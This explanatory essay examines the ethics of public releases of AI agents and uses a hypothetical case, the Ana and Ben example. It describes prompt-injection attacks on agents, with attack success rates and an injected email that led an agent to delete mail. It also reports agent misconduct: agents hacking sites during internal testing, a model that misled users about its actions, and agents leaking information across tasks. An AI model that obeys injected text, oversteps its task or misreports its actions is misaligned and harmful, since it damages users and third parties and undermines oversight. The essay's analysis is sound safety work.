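# Users and third parties as risk-bearers in public previews of AI agents

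## What an agent preview is and who bears its risks

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through software and accounts, such as by clicking, sending, buying or deleting. It can buy a train ticket to Vienna, for example, whereas a chatbot can only describe the trains. Since late 2024, several companies have offered agents to the public while warning that they still make mistakes. Some of these offers have been called "research previews", meaning public or invited releases of a product that its developer describes as unfinished and expects to learn from.

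The developer is the company that builds and offers the agent. The user is the person who accepts the terms and gives the agent its task. Sometimes there is also a deployer, a business that uses a developer's agent for its own customers or staff, such as a travel agency that uses one to handle bookings. A third party, or outsider, is anyone the agent affects who has no agreement with the developer about it. Developers release early partly because real use reveals faults that their own tests miss. Those faults can harm people who never signed up, as well as users.

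### How an agent acts

Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, is a clear example. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model works from screenshots. It receives an image of a web page, identifies the buttons, menus and text fields, and produces the next cursor movement or keystrokes. It then receives a screenshot of the changed page and repeats the process until the task is complete. Because the agent uses the same buttons as a person, it can work on sites whose owners have made no arrangement with OpenAI.

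Later agents can also work through accounts the user connects, such as email, a calendar or a file store. The agent can search these accounts and, with the right permission, change what is in them. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (2026) that OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

An agent's wrong action may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it, and a careful reader may catch it first. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI tested the model on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, and counted 13 errors. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: the agent sent an email to the wrong recipient,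 twice removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food item. The sample was small and OpenAI chose the prompts, so the error rate is rough and less informative than the errors themselves. Of the five described here, four mainly affected the user, but the misdirected email also reached somebody who had nothing to do with the task.

OpenAI's main remedy was a confirmation step. The agent stops before an action with outside effects, such as a purchase, and waits for the user's approval. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent, and on 607 test tasks Operator asked in 92 percent of the cases that called for it. The overall rate for its successor, ChatGPT agent, was 91 percent, which OpenAI thought was an underestimate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports rates of 99.9 percent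 for high-stakes messages and 100 percent for payments. But people who get many requests start to approve them by reflex, a danger that Meta executives acknowledged in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. The user also gives the approval even when someone else would bear the loss.

Attackers can also sabotage an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in a page, message or file that the agent treats as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of input, and nothing in the words reliably marks which of them carry authority. A product page might contain an instruction for any visiting agent to copy the user's latest emails into a form. In tests in July 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent, using its visual browser, withstood 78 percent of attempts to extract data already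 in the conversation and 67 percent of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. Those tests left out the product's other filters.

The results for dots were far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model behind dots, describes 100 trials, each with 166 malicious emails among 334 harmless ones, in which no attack succeeded. (With only 100 trials, the true success rate could still be up to about 3 percent per trial.) Human testers did find weaknesses, and OpenAI was still working on some of them at launch. It judged the release appropriate because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive prompts or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

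### The releases, October 2024 to December 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began the series in October 2024 with a public beta of "computer use", open to software developers through its programming interface.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which it called a research preview. It limited access to a small group so that it could watch real use and strengthen the safeguards before a broader release. The Verge reported that the group was made up of US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. When ChatGPT agent succeeded Operator on 17 July 2025, OpenAI still called Operator a "research preview" but described the new product as a launch. It listed "broader user reach" among the new product's new risks. Subscribers to the Pro, Plus and Team plans could use ChatGPT agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates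 complex tasks*.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* for 22 May 2026 list workspace agents as "generally available" to business and educational customers. That label usually marks a finished product. The customers become deployers when they set the agents to work for their staff.

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, straight to a mass audience. Muse, announced on 8 September 2026, can send email, book travel and negotiate. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it a first step but does not use the word "preview" or "beta". Anyone in the United States could use it on a phone or on the web. According to Axios, the basic tier was free and higher tiers cost $20 or $100 a month. Millions of people downloaded Muse within the month, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

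OpenAI launched dots three weeks later, on 29 September. A dot works around the clock on its own cloud computer and can look for useful work without a prompt. In the system card, OpenAI called this a "public launch". The first users were Pro and Business Premium subscribers in certain markets. Large organisations could also try dots if an administrator switched them on, in what Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* described as a beta. In November the company began a test with a small number of subscribers to Plus, the $20 plan. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI's engineering lead said he looked forward to their continued feedback. On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers generally, and to Plus and Pro users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where regulatory approval had taken longer. In *Dots opens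 up*, Ortiz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told her the company started narrowly because dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them.

So developers used the word "preview" less as the audience grew. Going by how their developers presented them, neither Muse nor dots is strictly a research preview. But OpenAI released dots much as it had released Operator. It started with a small group, gathered feedback, admitted more people, and committed to keep testing and fixing throughout deployment. It would be odd if dropping the word "preview" from an announcement released a developer from a duty to outsiders. The ethical questions about previews therefore also apply to launched agents, to the extent that their developers are still learning from what goes wrong.

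### Ana, Ben and the four parties at risk

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the parties. Ana joins an agent preview, connects her email account and asks the agent to sell her bicycle. The agent posts an advertisement on a marketplace site and answers enquiries there. One buyer asks how old the bicycle is. The agent searches Ana's email, finds a thread in which she discussed the bicycle with her friend Ben, and sends the buyer the whole thread. The thread contains the year of purchase, but also Ben's home address, his phone number and some news about his health.

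This is plausible. OpenAI tested whether dots respect the limits of each job across many consecutive jobs in the same workspace. With five tasks between the first and the last, it flagged 8.6 percent of runs for moderate overstepping, which includes carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, it flagged 19.7 percent. It found no severe breaches, and a leak of somebody's medical news might well have counted as severe. But OpenAI classes overstepping as moderate when a reasonable user might not strongly object, and that standard leaves out the objections of third parties such as Ben.

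Ana can lose money, files, privacy and the goodwill of people to whom the agent writes in her name. She is also by far the best informed of the four. OpenAI tells users on its help pages that ChatGPT agent can reach their emails, files and account settings and act on their behalf, and that its safeguards do not eliminate all risks. Meta promises Muse's users a complete record of what the agent has done and plans to do. Ana also gains the most, since the agent does her chores, and she can stop a task, disconnect her email or give up the agent altogether. But she cannot take back a thread that the buyer has already read, although OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* assured users that they were "always in control".

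The marketplace site can lose staff time to disputes, and the trust of customers who think they are dealing with people. Ticket and booking services also worry about large numbers of agents competing persistently for scarce places. Developers have told websites little. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry found no statement specific to that product on how it behaves towards websites, and assumed that ChatGPT's general practice applied. The site may get a sale and a commission from an agent, and it can shut agents out if it can tell them from people. Axios reported that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. That penalty falls on the user, and the developer loses very little.

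Ben is an account holder, which here means a person other than the user whose account or stored data the agent reaches. The term also covers a colleague who shares a document with Ana and could lose work if the agent overwrites it. Ben loses privacy because the agent searches his messages in Ana's mailbox. Nobody told him that it would, and he gets nothing from the sale of the bicycle. Account holders do sometimes benefit a little. In one of Meta's own examples, Muse remembers the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends dinner invitations, so the friends presumably get food that suits them. But a computer in Meta's cloud then holds a fact about their diet, and perhaps about their health or religion, which the user can tell Muse to forget but the friends cannot.

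Some safeguards protect other outsiders more than they protect Ben. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that OpenAI limits dots to reading the connected apps when they look for useful work unprompted. This spares people unexpected messages, but it doesn't help someone who objects to the agent reading his emails. To opt out, Ben would have to ask all his correspondents not to connect their mailboxes, and he can't tell who already has.

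The buyer is a recipient, a person or organisation that receives a message, order, request or piece of code from the agent. Recipients can waste time on a mistaken message or lose money by relying on it, as a restaurant does when it cooks a meal that nobody wanted. This buyer has also received a stranger's medical news, though he may benefit by getting a decent bicycle. He may not know that he is corresponding with an agent. OpenAI's rules for Operator forbade users to misrepresent to others how far they were engaging with an agent, but did not clearly require anyone to disclose the agent's involvement. Ortiz reported that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, which might make them easier to recognise. The buyer can end the exchange at any time after he receives the first message.

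Ben's leak raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the risk is acceptable, meaning small enough, and the good it serves large enough, for a developer to impose it; whether the person who bears the risk accepted it; and who pays if it leads to a loss. Answering one does not answer the others. Ana accepted a risk when she agreed to the terms, but her agreement would not make that risk acceptable if the developer had released the agent with a known and easily fixed fault. Ben accepted nothing, yet a very small chance of such a leak may be one that people are entitled to impose on each other, much as drivers impose a small risk on pedestrians. If the developer compensates Ben in full, the money may cover his loss, but it does not mean that he gave permission or that the developer should have imposed the risk.

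## The argument for learning about agents through public use

Developers have given much the same reasons for releasing unfinished agents since they began doing so. In *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024), Anthropic argued that it was probably better to let AI systems operate computers while its models were still fairly weak, so that it could start work on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high". In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI said it was starting small to learn from users and improve the agent.

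OpenAI gave a more specific reason in Operator's system card. It had advised its red teamers, people who try to make a product misbehave, to avoid tasks that could do real harm, so some of them built mock websites and emails instead. OpenAI accepted that they might therefore have missed the worst real-world risks, which was why it began with a limited preview. This reasoning is somewhat awkward, because OpenAI restricted its testers to avoid harm and then gave the resulting gap in its knowledge as a reason to let subscribers use the agent on real sites, though with safeguards.

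Anthropic made a similar case in *Piloting Claude in Chrome* in August 2025, when it invited 1,000 subscribers to try an agent in their web browsers. It said internal tests cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the malicious content they encounter there. It also called browser agents inevitable and noted that others were already appearing.

Put together, the argument has five premises:

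1. Some of an agent's failures appear only in real use.
2. The harm that the agent can do at this stage is limited.
3. The developer observes the failures and corrects them.
4. The lessons prevent greater harm later.
5. The developer treats the people it exposes to risk fairly.

If all five hold, the developer may release the agent before it is reliable. Developers defend the first four more or less openly. They discuss the fifth, fairness, mostly in terms of users. Anthropic, for example, asked for testers who were "comfortable" with an agent acting for them.

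### What tests catch and what they miss

Tests before release catch many errors, including Operator's misdirected email and wrong food order. OpenAI also tried 31 prompt injections of kinds that had worked on earlier versions. Without safeguards the model followed 62 percent of them, and the finished model followed 23 percent, or about seven. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and thought only one was truly concerning, and a separate monitoring program caught that one. But 31 scenarios is a small sample, and because OpenAI drew them from weaknesses it already knew about, the results are weak evidence about new attacks.

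Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 cases built from 29 attack scenarios, using an optional mode in which the agent asks for approval less often. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2 percent afterwards. In one early successful attack, an email posing as a security notice told the agent to delete the user's messages, and the agent did so without asking. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate". The figure measures deliberate attacks, so an ordinary task was much less likely to go wrong, but Anthropic knew the rate when it began the pilot.

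The latest figures are far lower. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates of 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08 percent on its own test of the Chrome product with the slightly older Opus 4.8.

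Fewer figures are available on mistakes agents make without an attacker involved. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI gave no count of errors like the one it had published for Operator. It did report how often the agent asked for confirmation, and that the agent passed all eight manual tests for leaking sensitive data. The closest recent evidence is OpenAI's test of whether dots respect the limits of each job.

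Success rates also depend heavily on the test. With safeguards on, Claude Opus 4.5 followed 1.4 percent of attacks on Anthropic's own test. On Gray Swan's test, a single strong attack worked 4.7 percent of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts worked 63 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat described an even wider spread for Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but when the model worked through a graphical interface, 57.1 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt despite the safeguards.

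Running more tests of the same kind may not help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on attacks that automated tools had found. After training on 7,132 attacks from one tool, the model fell for unfamiliar attacks in as many as 19 of 40 tasks. After training on 4,282 attacks from another tool, it fell for them in at most 11 of 40. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks in different words. The study was small and used deliberately hard tasks. The result is a reason for caution about simulated testing, but the researchers' remedy was to reward the tool for finding new techniques, which did not require public use.

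The best evidence that real use exposes failures that tests miss comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). When OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access and built new tests from those failures. The first premise is therefore true, but it does not specify who the users must be, and OpenAI found these failures without a public release.

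### How much harm an early agent can do

In October 2024 the harm was limited partly because the agent could do little. While Anthropic was recording a demonstration, Claude switched from its task to browsing photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic reported that Claude completed 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use on which people usually score 70 to 75 percent. Three months later the model behind Operator scored 38.1 percent on the same test, according to OpenAI.

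Anthropic had also said that its models then needed only the second level of its safety standards. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 under the third level as a precaution, although it had not established that the model required this level. The levels mainly concern catastrophic risks, not errors such as sending an email to the wrong person. Even so, Anthropic's strongest model no longer met the second-level condition when the Chrome pilot began.

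More recent events make it harder to assume that the harm is small. Business Standard reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian government health website during internal testing. OpenAI launched dots the day after it shelved a more powerful model that had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). None of this happened in a public preview, and the public products have restrictions that internal models may lack, but it still counts against the idea that agents of this generation can only make small mistakes.

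The number of users matters as much as the ability of the agent. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites an estimate of 2.8 million downloads of Muse in its first two weeks, 2,800 times the size of Anthropic's original pilot. Not everyone who downloads an agent uses it, but if they all did, and each user's agent failed as often as in the pilot, there would be 2,800 times as many failures. Anthropic's point about timing still holds, because harm today may well be smaller than harm from a later, more capable agent, though it may not be small.

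### From failures to safeguards

Anthropic's browser agent is a well-documented case of a safeguard that changed during a preview. When the pilot began, Anthropic had started to test classifiers, programs that scan what the agent reads for suspicious instructions. By 24 November 2025 it had improved both the classifiers and how they steer the agent after flagging an attack. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* compares the old and new safeguards by running the same automated attacker against both, with 100 attempts in each test environment. With the Sonnet 4 model, the new safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 10.7 to 2.0 percent. With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the rate was 7.6 percent under the old safeguards and 1.4 percent under the new ones, so most of the gain came from the safeguards rather than the model. Anthropic then opened the agent to all subscribers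 to its Max plan, and a month later to its other paid plans.

It is harder to tell what the pilot contributed. Anthropic had promised to use examples from it to refine the classifiers, and probably did. But Anthropic credited the progress to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and constant probing by human experts, and mentioned no incident from a pilot user. Outsiders can't tell whether it could have made the same improvement without the 1,000 subscribers. OpenAI had made a similar improvement to Operator without public users. Before the release, red teamers found new attacks in a single session, and OpenAI raised its monitor's detection rate from 79 to 99 percent within a day.

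A preview does not guarantee a safer successor. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent refused 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, while the later version of Operator, its predecessor, refused 98 percent. ChatGPT agent was also worse at resisting attempts to make it fetch and leak data. Developers can use what they learn from a preview to loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. OpenAI said it might revisit the rule that users must watch the agent on sensitive sites, depending partly on what it learned from deployment.

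Correction also depends on whether the developer agrees that there is a fault. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a security firm's reports of weaknesses in the browsers inside five AI coding tools. Cursor and GitHub Copilot now have fixes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because their software already asks users whether they trust a project, and OpenAI had not replied after three months.

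Developers publish very little about harm during previews. Anthropic's announcement of the pilot, the two later updates to it, and the company's account of the improved safeguards include no count of lost emails, leaked data or mistaken purchases among participants. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI compared the new agent with Operator on test sets, but those comparisons don't show what happened to Operator's users. There may have been hardly any harm, but readers can't distinguish a safe preview from one in which few people complained unless the developer reports how much harm it found and how it looked for it.

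Harm to outsiders is especially easy to miss. Before a developer can learn from a complaint that Ana's agent leaked Ben's address, somebody has to notice the leak, realise that an agent caused it and find out whose agent it was. Ana may never reread what the agent sent, Ben doesn't know about the leak, and the buyer has little reason to complain. Monitoring helps somewhat, but OpenAI described its automated and human review of Operator as a way to look for new threats, and an email thread sent in answer to a buyer's question looks like ordinary correspondence. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore tend to fix what bothers its users and may never hear about failures that suit them, such as an agent getting a table by pestering a booking service.

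Observation can be slow even with full access to the records. Business Standard reported that two months after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI was still working out the full extent of its agents' activity and had recently said that the agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

Even if the developer finds a failure and fixes it, whether this prevents greater harm later depends on what would otherwise have happened. If browser agents are coming anyway, as Anthropic believes, it is better to find their weaknesses with 1,000 users than with 100 million. This is reasonable, but a developer that releases an agent helps make its own prediction come true. Lessons about prompt injection probably carry over well, because every agent reads text that it can't trust. Lessons about mistakes may carry over less well from Operator, which worked through a browser under supervision, to dots, which work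 overnight across thousands of apps. Success also brings a wider release, and if a developer halves the failure rate and then admits ten times as many users, there will be five times as many failures. The fourth premise is plausible for particular weaknesses, but nobody has published figures that establish it for harm as a whole.

### Five ways to learn

Open release is only one way to learn about an agent, and the alternatives expose different people.

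| Method | What it can reveal | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sites | Mistakes and attacks that engineers can anticipate, under repeatable conditions | Almost nobody, if the agent cannot get out |
| Paid testers | New attacks and misuses that skilled people can devise | The testers, and outsiders if a test touches real accounts |
| Sites that have agreed to take part | Faults on real pages and in real transactions, including costs to the site | The site and the user, and sometimes the site's suppliers and customers |
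| Invited cohort | What people really ask for, and what happens in their real accounts | The users who volunteered, and everyone whom their agents reach |
| Open release | Rare failures, unusual uses and attacks that need a large audience to be worthwhile | The same groups in far greater numbers |

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how engineers test the agent in the Chrome browser on thousands of simulated sites. The agent goes to the real address of a site such as YouTube, and a program intercepts the request and returns an imitation. This keeps the model from detecting the test and possibly behaving differently. Google considers it potentially "irresponsible" to test on the public web, since agents with unrestricted access can cause harm. However, engineers can only simulate sites and requests they have thought of. An internal test is also safe for outsiders only if the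 agent stays inside it, as the Hugging Face hack illustrates.

Anthropic says that human security researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. But paid testers spend their time looking for weaknesses, and may never find the ones that appear when someone tired is using an agent to sell a bicycle.

OpenAI was working with DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Uber and others when it launched Operator, but it did not confine the agent to their sites. If it had, the partners could have counted mistaken orders, cancelled them and reported back. A restaurant that cooked a mistaken DoorDash order would still have been affected without having agreed to anything with OpenAI. OpenAI's later Presence service, which builds agents for businesses, is closer to a trial with cooperating partners. The business sets the agent's limits, and its staff can test and approve corrections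 when, as OpenAI puts it, live sessions "reveal gaps".

An invited cohort protects users better than it protects their correspondents. Anthropic looked for pilot users without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, blocked financial sites and advised against using the agent for medical or legal matters. But if each of the 1,000 users had connected a mailbox with mail from 200 people, the agent could have accessed messages from up to 200,000 people whom Anthropic had never asked. A developer could avoid much of this exposure by giving the cohort new mailboxes and having members write to each other, although the mail would be less realistic.

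### When a narrower method would do

The most damaging objection to the developers' argument is that they often choose open release when a narrower method would teach them the same thing. OpenAI discovered Operator's misdirected email in a test, and Anthropic's red teamers discovered the attack that deleted a user's mail. Developers also have commercial reasons to release widely. Business Standard observed that OpenAI needs to grow quickly to pay for its data centres and keep up with its rivals. There is nothing wrong with selling a useful product, but the developer then has to justify the risk by the product's value to people, and can't justify all of it by what the release teaches.

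Developers reasonably reply that some failures are too rare for a small group to encounter. Suppose an agent makes a certain serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, which reaches 95 percent at about 300,000 tasks. If each person set ten tasks a week, a cohort of 1,000 would take 30 weeks to reach that number, while an audience of 2.8 million would take less than two hours.

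But the large audience also suffers the mistake much more often. The cohort could expect about three such failures in its 30 weeks, while the large audience could expect about 280 in the first week, nearly all of them after the developer could have learned what it needed. Learning faster is an advantage only if the developer can stop or correct the agent within hours.

The reply is stronger if most failures go unreported. A developer that relied on reports and heard of one failure in 100 would have to run the cohort for 3,000 weeks, so open release would be the only practical method. But the developer could also look for failures itself, for instance by reviewing tasks with users' permission or asking a sample of recipients whether they had wanted the agent's message. If it found half the failures, the cohort would need only 60 weeks.

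A developer can recruit a more varied group of users without recruiting a larger one. Operator's first users, who had all paid for an expensive subscription, were probably not much like the general public, but OpenAI had drawn its red teamers from 20 countries and could have chosen early users in the same way. A developer can't recruit real criminals, though, and they have little reason to design attacks for an agent with 1,000 users, so some attacks may appear only when the audience is large. This seems the best reason for an open release, and it favours expanding access in stages, with enough time at each stage for the developer to find out what has gone wrong.

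### Why fairness needs a separate argument

Even if the first four premises were all true, the fifth would not follow. If a developer secretly installed its agent on the computers of 1,000 customers, it would wrong them even if real use revealed failures that tests had missed, the harm was small, the developer corrected the faults, and later users were safer. The first four premises concern how much harm a release does and prevents, not whether anyone agreed to the risk, could have avoided it or will receive compensation.

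Users of an actual preview, unlike those of the secret one, accept its terms, which may make the preview fair to Ana. For Ben the two are the same, because he knows nothing about the agent in either case. He may benefit if agents later handle his messages more safely, as a defender could argue, but he would get the same benefit from a narrower test that taught the developer as much and left his messages alone. The people harmed by a preview may also not be the ones protected by what the developer learns from it. Research ethics rules and trials of driver-assistance software on public roads raise the same problem, that one group can bear a risk for the sake of another.

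## Is an agent preview an experiment on human subjects?

In the United States, most agent previews fall outside the legal category of human-subjects research because of who funds them and what the developer wants to learn. Neither fact makes a difference to Ben once a stranger has read about his health, so a developer may owe him some of what a researcher would, even where no research law applies.

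### The Belmont principles

American research ethics rests largely on the Department of Health and Human Services' *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979. The report sets out three principles. *Respect for persons* requires researchers to let people decide for themselves and to protect those who cannot, such as young children. In most cases, this means that subjects join voluntarily and with adequate information. *Beneficence* requires researchers to avoid harming people, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. In the nineteenth century, for example, the subjects were usually poor ward patients, while the improved care went mainly to private patients.

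The commission anticipated something like the developers' argument. It cited the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that it is wrong to injure one person, however much others would benefit. But it pointed out that people must learn what is harmful in order to avoid it, and that learning this may require exposing someone to risk. It offered no formula for deciding when such a risk is justified.

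The commission also separated research from practice. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment to help a patient is not doing research merely because the treatment is new or called "experimental". By the same reasoning, the phrase "research preview" did not turn Operator into research. However, the commission wanted formal research on radically new procedures at an early stage, and review of any activity with an element of research. A developer that relies on the distinction also has to address this advice.

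### Ana, Ben and the others under the Common Rule

HHS's regulation *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), better known as the Common Rule, puts these principles into effect. It applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. It defines "research" as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A "human subject" is a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction and then studies it, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that identifies the person.

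If a university with a federal grant had built Ana's agent and released it in order to publish a study of how agents handle private information, the rule would bind the university and the work would be research. The remaining question is who the subjects would be.

Ana is a human subject because the university deals with her directly, changes her surroundings by putting an agent into her mailbox, and studies the instructions and approvals she gives. Whether she was one would be less clear if the university analysed only whether the agent clicked the right buttons, since that information is about the software.

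Ben never deals with the university, but he may still be a subject because of his private information. Private information includes anything a person has given for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay private, such as a medical record, which is HHS's example. Medical news in an email to a friend seems to fit, and Ben's address is in the thread. So he becomes a subject when a researcher opens the thread to find out what went wrong. If no researcher ever obtains the thread, he may not be a subject, even though the buyer has read it. The university could therefore avoid having Ben as a subject by not investigating what happened to him.

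The marketplace is a company, so it cannot be a human subject. One of its employees could be, for instance if the university studied how she handled complaints about the agent. The buyer is a subject if the university analyses his replies to the agent. Otherwise he is a bystander, someone the study puts at risk but does not study.

Even research subjects cannot always refuse, because a review board, the committee that must approve such research, may waive consent. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, be impracticable without the waiver, and not harm the subjects' rights or welfare by waiving consent. If it uses identifiable information, the researchers must also show that they could not practicably use information without identifiers. Where appropriate, they must tell the subjects more afterwards. Minimal risk means that neither the probability nor the size of the expected harm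 is greater than in daily life or routine examinations. A board might accept a one-in-a-million chance of a leak like Ben's and reject a one-in-a-hundred chance. If it accepted the risk, the university might get permission to search his messages without asking him, but it would first have to explain the risk to people outside the project.

### Why company previews fall outside the rule

The Common Rule normally does not bind a company that releases an agent with its own money. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) gives this as the reason the rule did not apply to Facebook, although many universities apply it to all their research on people. According to Fiske and Hauser, in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, the only protection for participants in commercial online experiments is use agreements, which they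 typically do not read.

Most previews would probably also fail to meet the rule's definition of research. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) reports that Google ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that attracted the most clicks. Lawyers do not usually count this as research under the rule, because Google wanted to improve a product rather than add to general knowledge. Agent previews are closer to research, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish test methods and attack rates that other developers can use. A preview designed to produce such findings could well meet the definition, though it would still be privately funded research by a private company.

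American law treats some private products differently. The Food and Drug Administration's definition of research, quoted in Marshall University's guidance for its staff, covers any experiment that involves a test article, such as a new drug, and human subjects, whether or not the company seeks generalizable knowledge. A drug company therefore needs review even for a trial it pays for itself. An email agent is not a drug or a medical device, so a developer that funds its own preview can generally avoid review.

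The moral reasons for review depend on how large the risk is, whether the people who bear it know about it, and whether whoever decides to impose it stands to gain, not on funding or publication. The Petrie-Flom Center noted that the controversy over Facebook's manipulation of its users' emotions would not have arisen if the company had done it for internal purposes only. It would be strange, though, if a company owed people less because it kept its findings to itself. Developers already publish little about the harm in previews, and a moral rule that followed the legal one would give them another reason to withhold it.

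### Facebook's emotional contagion study

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the stream of posts from friends on the site's main page. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that a program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. For some users, Facebook withheld some of their friends' positive posts, and for others, some of the negative ones. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being omitted at any given viewing. For control groups, Facebook omitted a comparable number of posts at random.

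When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it showed them fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effects were tiny, about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, but an average can't rule out a worse effect on a few vulnerable people.

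Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University at the time of the study, but Cornell's review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics complained that users had agreed only to the standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Social Science Space reported some doubt about whether the terms allowed research at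 the time of the experiment. Facebook and the lead author apologised. The backlash had surprised them, according to *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019).

The critics were right that users had not consented, even though the harm was probably very small. A general policy might tell people that Facebook will study their data, but users could not refuse this experiment because they did not know about it. Ana is in a better position because she chose an agent that its developer calls unfinished, and she knows which accounts it can reach. But if the developer secretly switched off half the confirmations for half the users to see how many mistakes followed, her acceptance of the terms would not count as consent to that experiment any more than the Facebook users' did.

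The study also affected the friends whose posts Facebook withheld, though the figure of 689,003 does not count people on that basis. Those friends had at least accepted Facebook's policy themselves, whereas Ben may have no account with Ana's developer.

### Covert AI comments on Reddit

The people in the Zurich study were closer to the position of Ana's buyer. They were members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark called a delta to a commenter who changes their mind. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025 without disclosing that AI wrote them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments, which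 earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13.

The AI posed as a rape survivor in one comment and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter in another. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the researchers also used an AI model to infer members' age, race, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts, to tailor the arguments to them. Members had not consented, and the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated posts. The team did not tell the moderators about the experiment until March.

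The abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) justifies the researchers' interest by the danger that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. Their draft claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. That would be worth knowing, but the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the persuasiveness of its models with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The methods were not equivalent, because a downloaded copy can't show how a member would have answered a new comment, but the team could have recruited volunteers for live debates.

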